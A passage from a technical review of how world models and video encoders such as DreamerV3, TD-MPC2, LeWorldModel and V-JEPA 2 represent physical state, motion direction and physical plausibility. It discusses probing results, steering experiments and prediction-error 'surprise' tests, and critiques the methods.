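| 10 | 60° | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 90° | 1 | −1 |

The probe stays perfect because it reads encodings of real images and never involves the predictor.

LeWorldModel shows a similar pattern on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Maes and colleagues found that predictions from nonlinear probes on single latent states correlated with the agent's location at 0.998, the block's location at 0.999 and its angle at 0.990. Linear probes reached 0.974, 0.986 and 0.902. An independent blog post, *Probing LeWM*, found that in rollouts on the same task, the cosine distance between predicted and real latent states rose from about 0.1 after one step to 0.8 after ten. By then it made almost no difference whether the model received the real actions,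 random ones or zeros.

LRC can also be misleading on its own. An encoder that stored only the wheel's colour, which is constant within an episode but differs between episodes, would score a perfect 1 and contain no information about the angle. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also measured how well probes could decode the physical state.

### Good control with poor forecasts

Their detailed figures are for CartPole. The velocity error below is a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so 100 means that the latent state is no help in reading velocity. These are the versions trained on the true state:

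| Model | LRC at 10 steps (%) | LRC at 30 steps (%) | Reward | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 | 2.28 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 | 1.18 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 | 0.73 |

Camera images lowered the scores, drastically for TD-MPC2. The rows marked "plus velocity" come from an experiment that supplied the true velocities alongside the images.

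| Model and camera input | LRC at 10 steps (%) | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8 | 9.51 |
| DreamerV3, plus velocity | 37.9 | 8.06 |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6 | 11.45 |
| TD-MPC2, three frames plus velocity | 80.8 | 1.90 |
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 27.7 | 130.61 |
| TD-MPC2, one frame plus velocity | 79.5 | 1.81 |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 96.7 | 10.16 |
| LeWorldModel, three frames plus velocity | 99.6 | 1.29 |
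| LeWorldModel, one frame | 79.4 | 130.39 |
| LeWorldModel, one frame plus velocity | 99.3 | 1.28 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 nevertheless control the cart very well from images. In *world2vec*, a paper from the same group, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) report CartPole rewards of 899 for DreamerV3 and 894 for TD-MPC2, out of a possible 1,000. The clearest case is TD-MPC2 with one frame and supplied velocities, which earned a reward of 865 even though its LRC fell from 79.5 per cent at 10 steps to 5.0 per cent at 30.

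LeWorldModel shows that an agent can forecast accurately and still perform poorly. With three frames, it scored 96.7 per cent at 10 steps but earned a reward of only 151. This is partly because 30 steps of CartPole last well under a second. Swinging the pole up takes longer, so accurate forecasts over this range aren't enough to plan the whole movement.

The claim that no model succeeds by being faithful fits the camera-based versions best. When LeWorldModel was trained on the true state, it earned a good reward and looked close to faithful, with an LRC of 99.9 per cent at 30 steps and a velocity error below 1 per cent.

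I also wouldn't compare LRC between models too closely, because each model is scored in its own latent space. LeWorldModel with one frame had no usable velocity information but still scored 79.4 per cent at 10 steps. The rollouts start at the beginning of an episode, when the cart and pole are barely moving, so a model that encodes only positions may do well for the first ten steps.

### Velocities that one image cannot show

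The models must infer the pole's falling speed from several frames, and the table suggests that they do so imprecisely. The researchers supplied the velocities only at the start of each rollout, and the model had to carry them forward. This helped TD-MPC2 greatly, but it still reached only 80.8 per cent, well below the 97.4 per cent it reached with the true state. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178.

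Supplying velocities did not help DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say the velocities had no effect on its rollouts, but their table shows LRC falling from 63.8 to 37.9 per cent, and the reward fell too. They suggest a mismatch between DreamerV3's encoder, which received the velocities, and the component that forecasts without observations, which did not. There also seems to be a simpler problem, because the intervention barely changed what a probe could read about velocity. The velocity error fell only from 9.51 to 8.06 per cent in DreamerV3, but from over 10 per cent to below 2 in the other two models. The intervention was therefore a poor test of whether better velocity information would improve the forecasts.

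The Push-T probes provide no evidence on this because Maes and colleagues probed positions and an angle but no velocities, and because LeWorldModel, like IRIS's tokenizer, encodes each frame separately.

### Observations that tangle the state

Images also differ from the physical state because a small movement of the pole changes many pixels in a complicated way. To study this difficulty on its own, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with CartPole's five state variables, passed through a fixed scrambling function with up to three layers. The function is invertible, so it loses no information.

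LeWorldModel solved the task when observations were unscrambled or scrambled with one layer, but failed with two or three layers. LRC fell along with the reward. The error in decoding positions was about 0.5 per cent with one layer and above 1.5 per cent with two. The camera version, which also failed, had an error slightly above 1 per cent. The researchers conclude that current training objectives are poor at recovering the state from tangled observations, even when those observations contain all the information. But a position error of 1.5 per cent is small, so imprecise positions may not be why the planner failed. Errors in velocity or in the learned dynamics could matter more. The experiment also used only one scrambling function at each depth, and another of the same depth might be easier or harder.

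### What the training loss leaves out

A model trained to predict only the next frame gains little from encoding velocity. If two objects differ in speed by 0.2 units per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, their positions differ by 0.01 units after one step and by up to 0.16 units after sixteen, so ignoring speed makes only the longer forecast much worse.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested this in POKEWORLD, a simulated arena where a robot finger pushes a disc-shaped object. They trained small models similar to LeWorldModel and changed one design choice at a time. With LeWorldModel's default regularisation and only next-step prediction, linear probes recovered the object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.05 and its velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.11. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.35. With weaker regularisation,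 the velocity score rose from 0.30 to 0.64. Training three next-step predictors with the same total weight helped much less, so the gain came mainly from the longer horizon. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar but more mixed result for Push-T. Training on longer action sequences improved nonlinear probes for all three quantities, but linear probes recovered the block's angle less well than in the original model.

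POKEWORLD's main purpose is to test for physical properties that no single image shows. The objects look identical but differ between episodes in mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$. An object with velocity $v$ obeys

$$m\dot v = f_c - \gamma m v + f_w, \qquad f_c = k\,d^{3/2}\,n$$

where $f_c$ is the finger's push, $f_w$ the force from a wall, $d$ the overlap between finger and object, and $n$ the direction of contact. Drag shows in how quickly a free object slows down, mass in how much a push changes its speed, and stiffness mostly in the peak force at contact.

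Weak probe scores could simply mean that the sensors don't reveal a property, so Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each property from the raw observations for comparison. The table gives $R^2$ for the contact phases of episodes.

| Model | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives images, predicts latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Also receives touch and finger readings | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
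| Receives images, also predicts touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Receives and predicts everything | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Reference network | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Giving the model touch as an input did not make stiffness easier to read from its representation, but training it to predict touch did. Squared-error training improves a representation only where the extra information changes the expected target, and stiffness hardly changes the future images.

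A model can score higher than a reference network. For stiffness, the model that predicted touch from images alone scored 0.43, while a reference network given only the visible object's motion and the actions scored −0.03. This may be because the reference network received a trajectory extracted from the images rather than the images themselves.

The effect of inputs and targets also appeared in recordings of a real robot arm. Tan and colleagues could decode the current force on the wrist from an untrained network with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After the network was trained with force as an input but only latent states as targets, the score fell to −0.16, meaning the force could no longer be decoded. When the network also had to predict force and pose, the score was 0.88, so training preserved the force information but did not make it easier to decode.

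### Readable properties and correct forecasts

Tan and colleagues also checked whether forecasts respond to these properties. They regressed the model's forecast and the simulator's outcome each on a property, then divided the forecast's slope by the outcome's slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast varies with the property as much as the simulated outcome does, and a ratio of 0 means the forecast doesn't vary with the property.

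For drag, probe accuracy did not match forecast accuracy. When an object glided freely, probes read drag from the model in the table's fourth row better than during contact, but still well below the reference. Yet the model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04. Probes read drag almost perfectly from another model, trained on extra targets designed to expose the three properties, but that model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

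For mass, the extra targets raised the probe score from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push varied with mass only 23 per cent as much as it should have, and the overall error of that prediction did not fall. This fits the proposal in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) that world models tend to continue a motion instead of computing the effect of forces. A model could also forecast glides well by continuing a visible slowdown, without representing drag.

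Tan and colleagues then froze the models and trained new prediction heads. Heads trained to predict how much difference a push makes had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.34 for heads trained on future latent states. They infer that the head's objective limits the forecast more than the representation does. However, the error also fell to 0.19 on a model from which probes could barely read mass, and the forecasts there hardly depended on mass. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better use of the current positions and speeds of the object and finger, which the heads also received.

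These slope ratios compare forecasts across episodes. They show that a forecast changes with drag or mass, but nobody edited a representation of either property, so the ratios don't meet the earlier standard for causal use.

### Training over longer rollouts

Schmidt and colleagues' world2vec trains a model to make long rollouts accurate. Its network $\hat f$ predicts a rate of change, and each step adds that change to the latent state:

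$$\hat z_{t+1} = \hat z_t + \Delta t\,\hat f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The training loss compares the rollout with real encodings over 10 to 40 steps, and the encoder receives three frames at a time. One version prevents collapse with SIGReg, as LeWorldModel does, and the other uses contrastive learning, which pushes the encodings of different observations apart. Both have about 300,000 parameters, compared with 5 to 18 million for the older models. The table gives results from images. Retrieval is how often the predicted latent state is closer to the true future frame than to 512 other frames.

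| Model | LRC at 1 second (%) | Retrieval (%) | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, SIGReg | 96.1 | 67.9 | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7 | 70.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

This is good evidence that small networks can learn accurate rollouts from images, without reward. The margin over LeWorldModel is somewhat inflated, because LeWorldModel's Reacher score of 0 comes from a model trained on a different dataset. A LeWorldModel trained on the same data as world2vec scored 95.2 per cent on Reacher, which would raise its average from 0 to about 32 per cent.

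On CartPole, a model with a very high LRC can still lack information about the physical state. Lengthening the SIGReg version's training rollouts from 1 step to 40 raised its LRC at one second from 0 to 88.9 per cent, but the $R^2$ for decoding the physical state stayed at about 0.39. The model became much better at predicting its latent state, but that state still omitted most of what a controller needs. The physical state could be decoded more accurately from the contrastive version, with an $R^2$ of about 0.80, but that version also failed at the task.

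Both versions did solve CartPole when they received scrambled positions and angles instead of images. Their reward fell only from about 850 with one scrambling layer to 700 with five, while models trained on single steps stayed between 200 and 300. A reward-free model can therefore control well from scrambled observations, so something else about the images must be causing the failure.

### Accuracy where the agent acts

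Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test may understate how well DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 model the situations they normally encounter. The test used 1,000 episodes of random forces, which rarely balance a pole, whereas a successful agent keeps it balanced for most of an episode. Both agents learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, but half of LeWorldModel's training episodes came from a random policy like the one in the test. The researchers also had episodes from a skilled policy, and computing LRC on those would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar states.

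DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 don't need accurate long rollouts to choose an action. DreamerV3's actor uses a latent state that the model corrects with each new image, and TD-MPC2 replans at every step. But DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, so large errors within a rollout should matter during training, at least in the states the agent visits.

Better prediction does not guarantee better planning either. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question the common practice of selecting models by prediction error. In Reacher, for example, Schmidt and colleagues found that the LeWorldModel with an LRC of 95.2 per cent reached only 14.7 per cent of goals 25 steps away, while the one trained on the other dataset, with an LRC of 0, reached 81.6 per cent. They suspect that the planner drives the first model into states that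 random episodes rarely contain. The planner's scoring rule can also be at fault. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score the end of a long plan but execute only its beginning. They fixed planning in two standard tasks by scoring the part that the agent would execute.

The environments are deliberately simple, which allows exact measurement but limits what the agents need to learn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, not as a law about all world models. Reacher may be a partial exception, since Schmidt and colleagues found that the reward-trained models predicted well there. It is the only one of the three tasks whose target changes between episodes, so an agent may need a more general model. Reacher also lacks the strong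 motion of a falling pole, so it would be easier to predict regardless of the agent's goals.

An overseer needs more from a forecast than the agent does, because judging whether a robot should avoid an unusual movement requires an accurate prediction of the result, even if the robot has almost never made that movement. For that purpose, episodes of random actions are a fairer test than episodes in which the agent chooses its actions.

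## How video encoders represent motion and physical plausibility

The world models discussed so far each learned a single game or a small simulation. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and researchers have used its encoder's latent states to plan a robot arm's movements. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this encoder represents moving objects as a physics engine does, by keeping a few explicit variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and updating them by general rules.

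The experiments compared three sizes of V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE-v2, a model trained to restore the hidden pixels in partly masked videos. They used only each model's frozen encoder, which receives a complete clip and makes no forecast, so they concern how the encoders represent motion that has already happened.

### Impossible events and a rolling ball

The IntPhys benchmark contains matched pairs of computer-generated videos, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible video, an object may vanish, turn from a cube into a cone, or suddenly reverse its path. The two videos differ only at one moment, so a probe can't distinguish them by colour or texture.

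For exact measurements, the researchers simulated a ball rolling across a floor and filmed it from above for two thirds of a second. They made 392 clips, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball starts from rest and accelerates at one of five rates.

V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into 1,568 patches, each covering 16×16 pixels and two frames, and every layer computes a vector for each patch. For each layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged these vectors over the clip and fitted a linear probe to the average. Averaging discards information about where things happen, so they also tried a stronger probe that received each patch's vector separately.

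### A jump one third of the way through

Probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers classified videos as possible or impossible with an accuracy near the 50 per cent expected by chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. It lay at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model and for all three kinds of violation. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one.

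The zone's name slightly overstates the results. Probes that detect shuffled frames also improved at this depth, whereas probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions did not. Detecting shuffled frames requires information about temporal order but not about whether objects are solid or permanent, so the zone may only be where the encoder combines information over time.

Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and declined towards the output. The researchers also trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer, and those trained on the middle layers did best on a test of surprise at impossible events. A monitor that reads only the encoder's output could therefore miss information from earlier layers.

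The high scores may not carry over to other tests of physical understanding. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues), which shares two authors with the first study, also probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The probes detected camera motion well, best at 60 to 70 per cent of the network's depth, but stayed near chance on intuitive physics. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used two other benchmarks and found that V-JEPA did best of three model families, especially when the probe could model changes over time. Results seem to depend a good deal on the probe and the benchmark, so the 85 to 95 per cent is best treated as a result about IntPhys.

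### Why speed comes before direction

Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. Earlier layers also carry direction signals, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction became readable from individual patches between layers 7 and 8. A probe trained on one half of the frame did not work on the other half until that point.

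Speed probably doesn't need this step. A faster ball changes more pixels between the two frames of a patch, and these changes add to the average wherever they occur. But direction depends on how the changes are arranged. The ball covers the floor at its front edge and uncovers it at its back edge, and an average over patches mixes the two.

Part of the early direction signal may come from the ball's position rather than its motion. The starting positions are spread evenly over a 4×4 metre square, so a ball that moves right usually ends up on the right. If the ball stays in view, its position in the last frame alone predicts its direction with an $R^2$ of about 0.6.

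Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same problem in real videos in *V-JEPA-LM*. They probed SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, and V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2. The probes distinguished leftward from rightward motion 97.4 per cent of the time in SigLIP and 98.8 per cent in V-JEPA, because the position at the start of the clip revealed the direction. Distinguishing a clip from its reversal is a fairer test, since both contain the same frames. On this test, the V-JEPA probe was right 80.8 per cent of the time and the SigLIP probe 65.3 per cent.

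### A circular code and its dimensions

At the end of the Physics Emergence Zone, many individual neurons respond to direction. Joseph and colleagues modelled each neuron's activation as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of motion. Each such neuron has a preferred direction, at which it is most active, and its activation falls off smoothly on either side. The preferred directions cover the full circle, much as they do among motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of primates. The researchers found no similar circle for speed.

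To estimate how many dimensions hold direction, they trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the probes failed. Direction occupied roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the zone and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility occupied about 20.

They then edited activations at layer 8 so that a growing number of these probes would give the same target direction, and measured the result with a separate probe fitted to other clips. The average error fell from 82.9° without an edit to 11.9° with 20 probes, but remained above 50° with five or fewer. The paper's main text reports an error below half a degree when all the probes are used, probably because the same probes were used to make the edit and to measure it. Joseph and colleagues conclude that steering motion direction takes coordinated changes along dozens of dimensions, whereas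 changing activations along a single direction is often enough in language models.

These counts may describe the procedure more than the network, because removing two well-chosen dimensions is enough to hide direction from a linear probe fitted by least squares. Let $u$ be the activation vector, $z = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and $C$ the covariance of $u$ with $z$, which has one column for the cosine and one for the sine. Removing from $u$ the two dimensions that these columns span reduces its covariance with $z$ to zero, so the probe can't beat a constant guess. The researchers' procedure removes other dimensions because a probe's weights also compensate for noise and, with a few hundred clips and 1,024 numbers per activation, fit some chance patterns.

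A similar argument applies to steering. Suppose $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{up}}$ are the average activations for clips in which the ball moves right and up. For any linear probe $p$,

$$p(u + \mu_{\text{up}} - \mu_{\text{right}}) = p(u) + p(\mu_{\text{up}}) - p(\mu_{\text{right}})$$

If the probe reads the two averages correctly, adding this vector should change its reading from right to up. The edits that failed were different interventions, which used single features, single probe axes or the circle of neurons. Even when direction involves hundreds of neurons, it can be easy to change by shifting their joint activity along one line.

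Either way, the experiment scored these edits only with probes. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's predictor would forecast a ball moving in the new direction, so it doesn't meet the standard for causal use that the velocity edits in the two-disc world model met.

### Five predictions of the physics-engine view

Joseph and colleagues derived five predictions from the idea of an internal physics engine and report evidence against all of them.

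| A physics engine would | What they found |
|---|---|
| Derive acceleration from velocity | Both become readable at the same depth |
| Store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction are separate |
| Reuse direction to judge plausibility | The two are nearly orthogonal |
| Use a few dimensions per variable | Direction spans dozens |
| Keep motion with the moving object | Many patches hold the direction |

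The ball clips can't show whether the encoder represents acceleration separately from average speed. Every accelerating ball starts from rest, so its average speed over the clip is exactly proportional to its acceleration, and rescaling a probe's estimate of one gives an estimate of the other. Separating the two would require balls that start at different speeds and then speed up or slow down at different rates.

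There is better evidence that speed and direction are separate. If the activations held only the velocity vector, with its length equal to the speed $v$, the best linear reading of direction would have

$$R^2 = \frac{(\mathbb E[v])^2}{\mathbb E[v^2]} = \frac{4^2}{20} = 0.8$$

for the seven speeds in the ball clips. The measured score reached 0.97, so the encoder must hold direction in a form that depends less on speed. This tells us which coordinates the encoder uses, but a physics engine could use them too.

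The researchers conclude that the encoder builds separate representations for separate tasks, mainly because direction and plausibility are nearly orthogonal. The dimensions used by the direction probes contained 7 to 13 per cent of the plausibility dimensions, about as much as random dimensions would. The average angle between the two sets was 69° to 75°. For speed and plausibility, the average angle was 80° to 83° and the overlap was at most about 3 per cent.

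But we should expect this result even if the encoder computes plausibility from direction. A network that detected when a ball changed direction without cause would still have to represent plausibility separately. A ball moving left is no more plausible than one moving right, so a good probe for plausibility should not depend on direction. A more informative experiment would erase direction at one layer and measure whether plausibility becomes harder to decode at later layers.

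The single ball is a weak test of how encoders link motion to objects, because there is no other object's motion to keep separate from the ball's. Joseph and colleagues found the same jump at one third depth in CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, but probes read the velocity of individual objects much less accurately in those videos.

### Removing attention to nearby patches

Direction and plausibility might depend on the same computation even if they don't share dimensions. Transformers pass information between patches through attention heads, and in the Physics Emergence Zone some heads attend mostly to patches that are close in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby patches in that zone's layers and fitted probes again. A time step in the table is two frames.

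| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Plausibility (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Scores on ImageNet, a test of classifying still images, hardly change in these rows, so the blocking didn't broadly damage the network. The researchers conclude that direction and plausibility rely on the same local processing.

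Direction and plausibility may draw on overlapping mechanisms rather than a single one, since the blocks in the table affect them differently. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility scores almost to chance but leaves direction fairly readable, while the combined block nearly eliminates direction and leaves plausibility well above chance. Blocking three patches or one time step alone barely affects direction, with scores of 0.95 and 0.94, so the encoder can apparently infer direction from neighbours in either space or time. Blocking an equal amount of distant attention, or local attention in other layers, would show how specific the effect is to local attention in these layers.

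### Direction in the earliest layers

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a workshop paper, seems to contradict Joseph and colleagues' finding that direction appears late. Its probes classified the direction of motion in 400 synthetic clips with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7. Layer 7 is close to the one-third mark of the 24-layer model, so the real disagreement is about the result at layer 4.

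Much of the difference between the two studies' results could come from how they measured success. The workshop paper's clips had eight directions, and a classifier only has to give the right one the highest score. Joseph and colleagues trained their probes to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which do not change with speed. An encoder that represented only the velocity vector would allow perfect classification but score only 0.8 on Joseph and colleagues' measure.

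Pooling also affects the layer at which probes detect direction. Joseph and colleagues found that probes on averaged activations reached moderate direction scores earlier than probes on single patches, because the average combines weak signals from across the frame. A probe on the whole frame's activations may therefore find direction at layer 4 even though no single patch encodes it. A classifier can also infer direction from location if a clip's starting position is related to its direction, as with the left and right motion in Kim and colleagues' videos. Both studies may well be correct about their own measures. Fitting both kinds of probe to both sets of clips would show how much pooling and starting position each contribute.

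The workshop paper goes beyond probing by removing the direction subspace at layer 7. This had 43 times the effect of removing random directions, and the study used four matched controls. The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 but only 5.3 on real videos. Such a ratio is most convincing when the controls remove as much of the activations' variation as the subspace does, because random directions usually account for little of that variation.

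According to the paper, the subspace occupies 57 per cent of the latent dimensions, or about 580 of 1,024. That figure probably counts how many of the 1,024 numbers take part in the code rather than the dimensions of the subspace, because the average activations for eight directions can differ along at most seven dimensions. The paper also reports that subspaces can align only moderately (a score of 0.35) yet retain 99 per cent of the causal effect. This again suggests that an encoder holds direction redundantly and the exact dimensions a method selects are partly arbitrary.

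### Steering the plausibility probe

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tried to control how VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder, represents physical plausibility. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length one. Alam fitted a probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos, then added its vector to the activation of every patch at layer 5. Adding the vector with a strength of 5 raised the probe's probability of "impossible" to 1 for the test videos, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered that probability to about 0.

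This outcome was certain in advance, because the same probe at the same layer supplied the vector and scored the result. Adding $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to the activations changes the probe's score to

$$w\cdot\Big(u + \alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big) + b = w\cdot u + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ always wins, whether or not $w$ has anything to do with physics. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect, and interprets this as evidence that the physics representation is localised. But a change at layer 6 can't alter a measurement at layer 5, which the network has already computed.

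The probe predicted plausibility only weakly. Its accuracy was 69.8 per cent at layer 0 and 70.1 per cent at layer 5, without the jump seen in V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues also found no reliable transition in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models.

Alam measured an angle of 90.0° between the plausibility vector and the direction of motion, and infers that the encoder represents them separately. But two random vectors with 768 entries are also usually within a few degrees of 90°. The study compared the angle with that of a random vector, which was 85.0°, but didn't inject random vectors to see how they affect the score. A useful version of the experiment would steer at layer 5 and score the result using something that isn't defined by the probe, such as the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder reconstructs.

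### Turning activations into eight symbols

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) trained a small module without labels to replace each of V-JEPA 2's patch vectors with the nearest of eight learned symbols. This method doesn't require choosing a physical quantity in advance. Counting the symbols gives a simple record for comparing videos.

The experiment used 75,264 patches from 48 clips of human actions. Liu compared pairs of actions chosen to differ in one physical respect, such as archery and bowling for the angle of the grasp, or marching and archery for the timing of movement. In every pair, the frequencies of the symbols differed between the two actions. The mutual information between symbol and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was between 0.036 and 0.117 bits. A choice between two actions contains at most 1 bit, so one symbol provides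 up to about 12 per cent of the information needed to tell them apart. Liu instead compares the results with a maximum of 3 bits, which is the capacity of eight symbols.

Archery ranges and bowling alleys also look different, and Liu acknowledges that the design can't separate the grasp from the setting. The reported significance, $p < 10^{-4}$, is hard to interpret if the test counts patches as independent observations, because each clip contributes 1,568 patches and there were at most ten clips per action.

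Liu argues that any structure in the symbols must come from V-JEPA 2's training, since the encoder was frozen. In a control that replaced the activations with random noise, mutual information was near zero, which shows that the module doesn't create differences on its own. However, the differences could already have been present in the pixels. Repeating the experiment with an untrained encoder of the same architecture would test that, and comparing two groups of clips of the same action would show how much the symbols vary from clip to clip.

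### Motion that a larger system ignores

An encoder's information about motion is useful only if the system built on that encoder uses it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Way Did It Move?* with LLaVA-Video-7B, which joins a vision encoder to a language model. Each video showed one object moving left, right, up or down, with randomised start and end positions. A linear probe recovered the direction from the vision encoder with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and probes inside the language model still reached about 95 per cent at the position where the model produces its answer. Yet the model answered correctly only 27.6 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance.

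Kim and colleagues found the same gap for speed when they built a language model on V-JEPA 2.1. A probe on the encoder could tell which of two copies of a clip was playing faster, or whether their speeds were equal, 86.7 per cent of the time. The complete model was right 33.7 per cent of the time, and chance was 33.3 per cent. When they added training videos whose correct answers depended on how they had altered the motion, the model's accuracy rose to 92.8 per cent. The encoder stayed frozen, so the extra training taught the rest of the model to use information the encoder already provided.

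Training on direction questions had a similar effect in Lee and colleagues' study, raising accuracy to 99.7 per cent on simple videos. Accuracy dropped when the videos showed real objects against natural backgrounds. Lee and colleagues computed a vector for each direction from differences between average activations. In the realistic videos, these vectors pointed the same way as before but were much shorter, and they attributed the drop to this. Restoring the vectors' length recovered much of the lost accuracy, so this simple edit changed the model's answers and not only what a probe could read.

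## Prediction error as a sign of physical understanding

Joseph and colleagues needed labelled videos to train probes that separate possible events from impossible ones. A model that forecasts video can be tested more directly, because its error measures how far an event departed from the forecast. If the error jumps when a ball vanishes, the model seems to have predicted that the ball would stay. But the error may also jump because the picture became harder to predict for some other reason, and several studies from 2026 try to tell these causes apart.

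### A test borrowed from infant psychology

Psychologists use the violation-of-expectation test to study what babies expect, since babies can't tell them. They show infants two matched scenes and time how long they look at each. In one scene, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, while in the other it never comes out. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. Researchers test video models in a similar way, but measure prediction error instead of looking time. They call this error "surprise", without implying that the model feels anything.

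Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model encodes $C$ frames of a clip $x$, predicts the representation of the next $M$ frames, and compares the prediction with the encoding of what really followed:

$$S_t = \lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x_{t:t+C})) - E_{\bar\theta}(x_{t:t+C+M})\rVert_1$$

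The second term keeps only the part of the encoding that belongs to the future frames. The window then slides along the clip, and the clip's score is either the average or the maximum of $S_t$. The model passes if the impossible clip gets the higher score.

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, and the first is high when the ball is visible. When the ball is due to reappear, the model predicts (0.8, 0.3). The possible clip gives (1.0, 0.2), so the surprise is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The impossible clip gives (0.0, 0.2), so the surprise is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

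| Part of the clip | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ball passes behind it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ball is due to reappear | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Afterwards | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The model passes on either measure. But a physically possible clip of a busier scene could easily average 0.4, which is higher than the average for this impossible clip, so the average is informative only when the two clips are otherwise identical.

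V-JEPA's real scores have this problem. In videos testing whether objects persist, the impossible clip's average surprise exceeded that of its matching possible clip by only about 0.008, while the scores of possible clips had a standard deviation of 0.016. The table gives error rates for these videos on IntPhys's private test set. For single clips, the rate is the chance that a random possible clip scores above a random impossible one.

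| Error rate (%) | Matched pairs | Single clips |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, average surprise | 0.3 | 38.3 |
| V-JEPA, maximum surprise | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| People | 12.5 | 24.0 |

A robot's alarm would face the harder, single-clip version, since no matched clip exists for what its camera sees.

### What V-JEPA's scores support

Given matched pairs of possible and impossible clips, V-JEPA picked out the impossible one 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP (simulated videos covering ten physical principles) and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab (filmed videos). VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that received both clips and had to say which was impossible.

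The successes mostly involve single objects. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks at detecting objects that vanish, jump or change shape, but showed no significant gain over them on colour changes, solidity or collisions. Some failures may reflect poor memory rather than a lack of physical understanding. InfLevel-lab's solidity and gravity tests require remembering an earlier video that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

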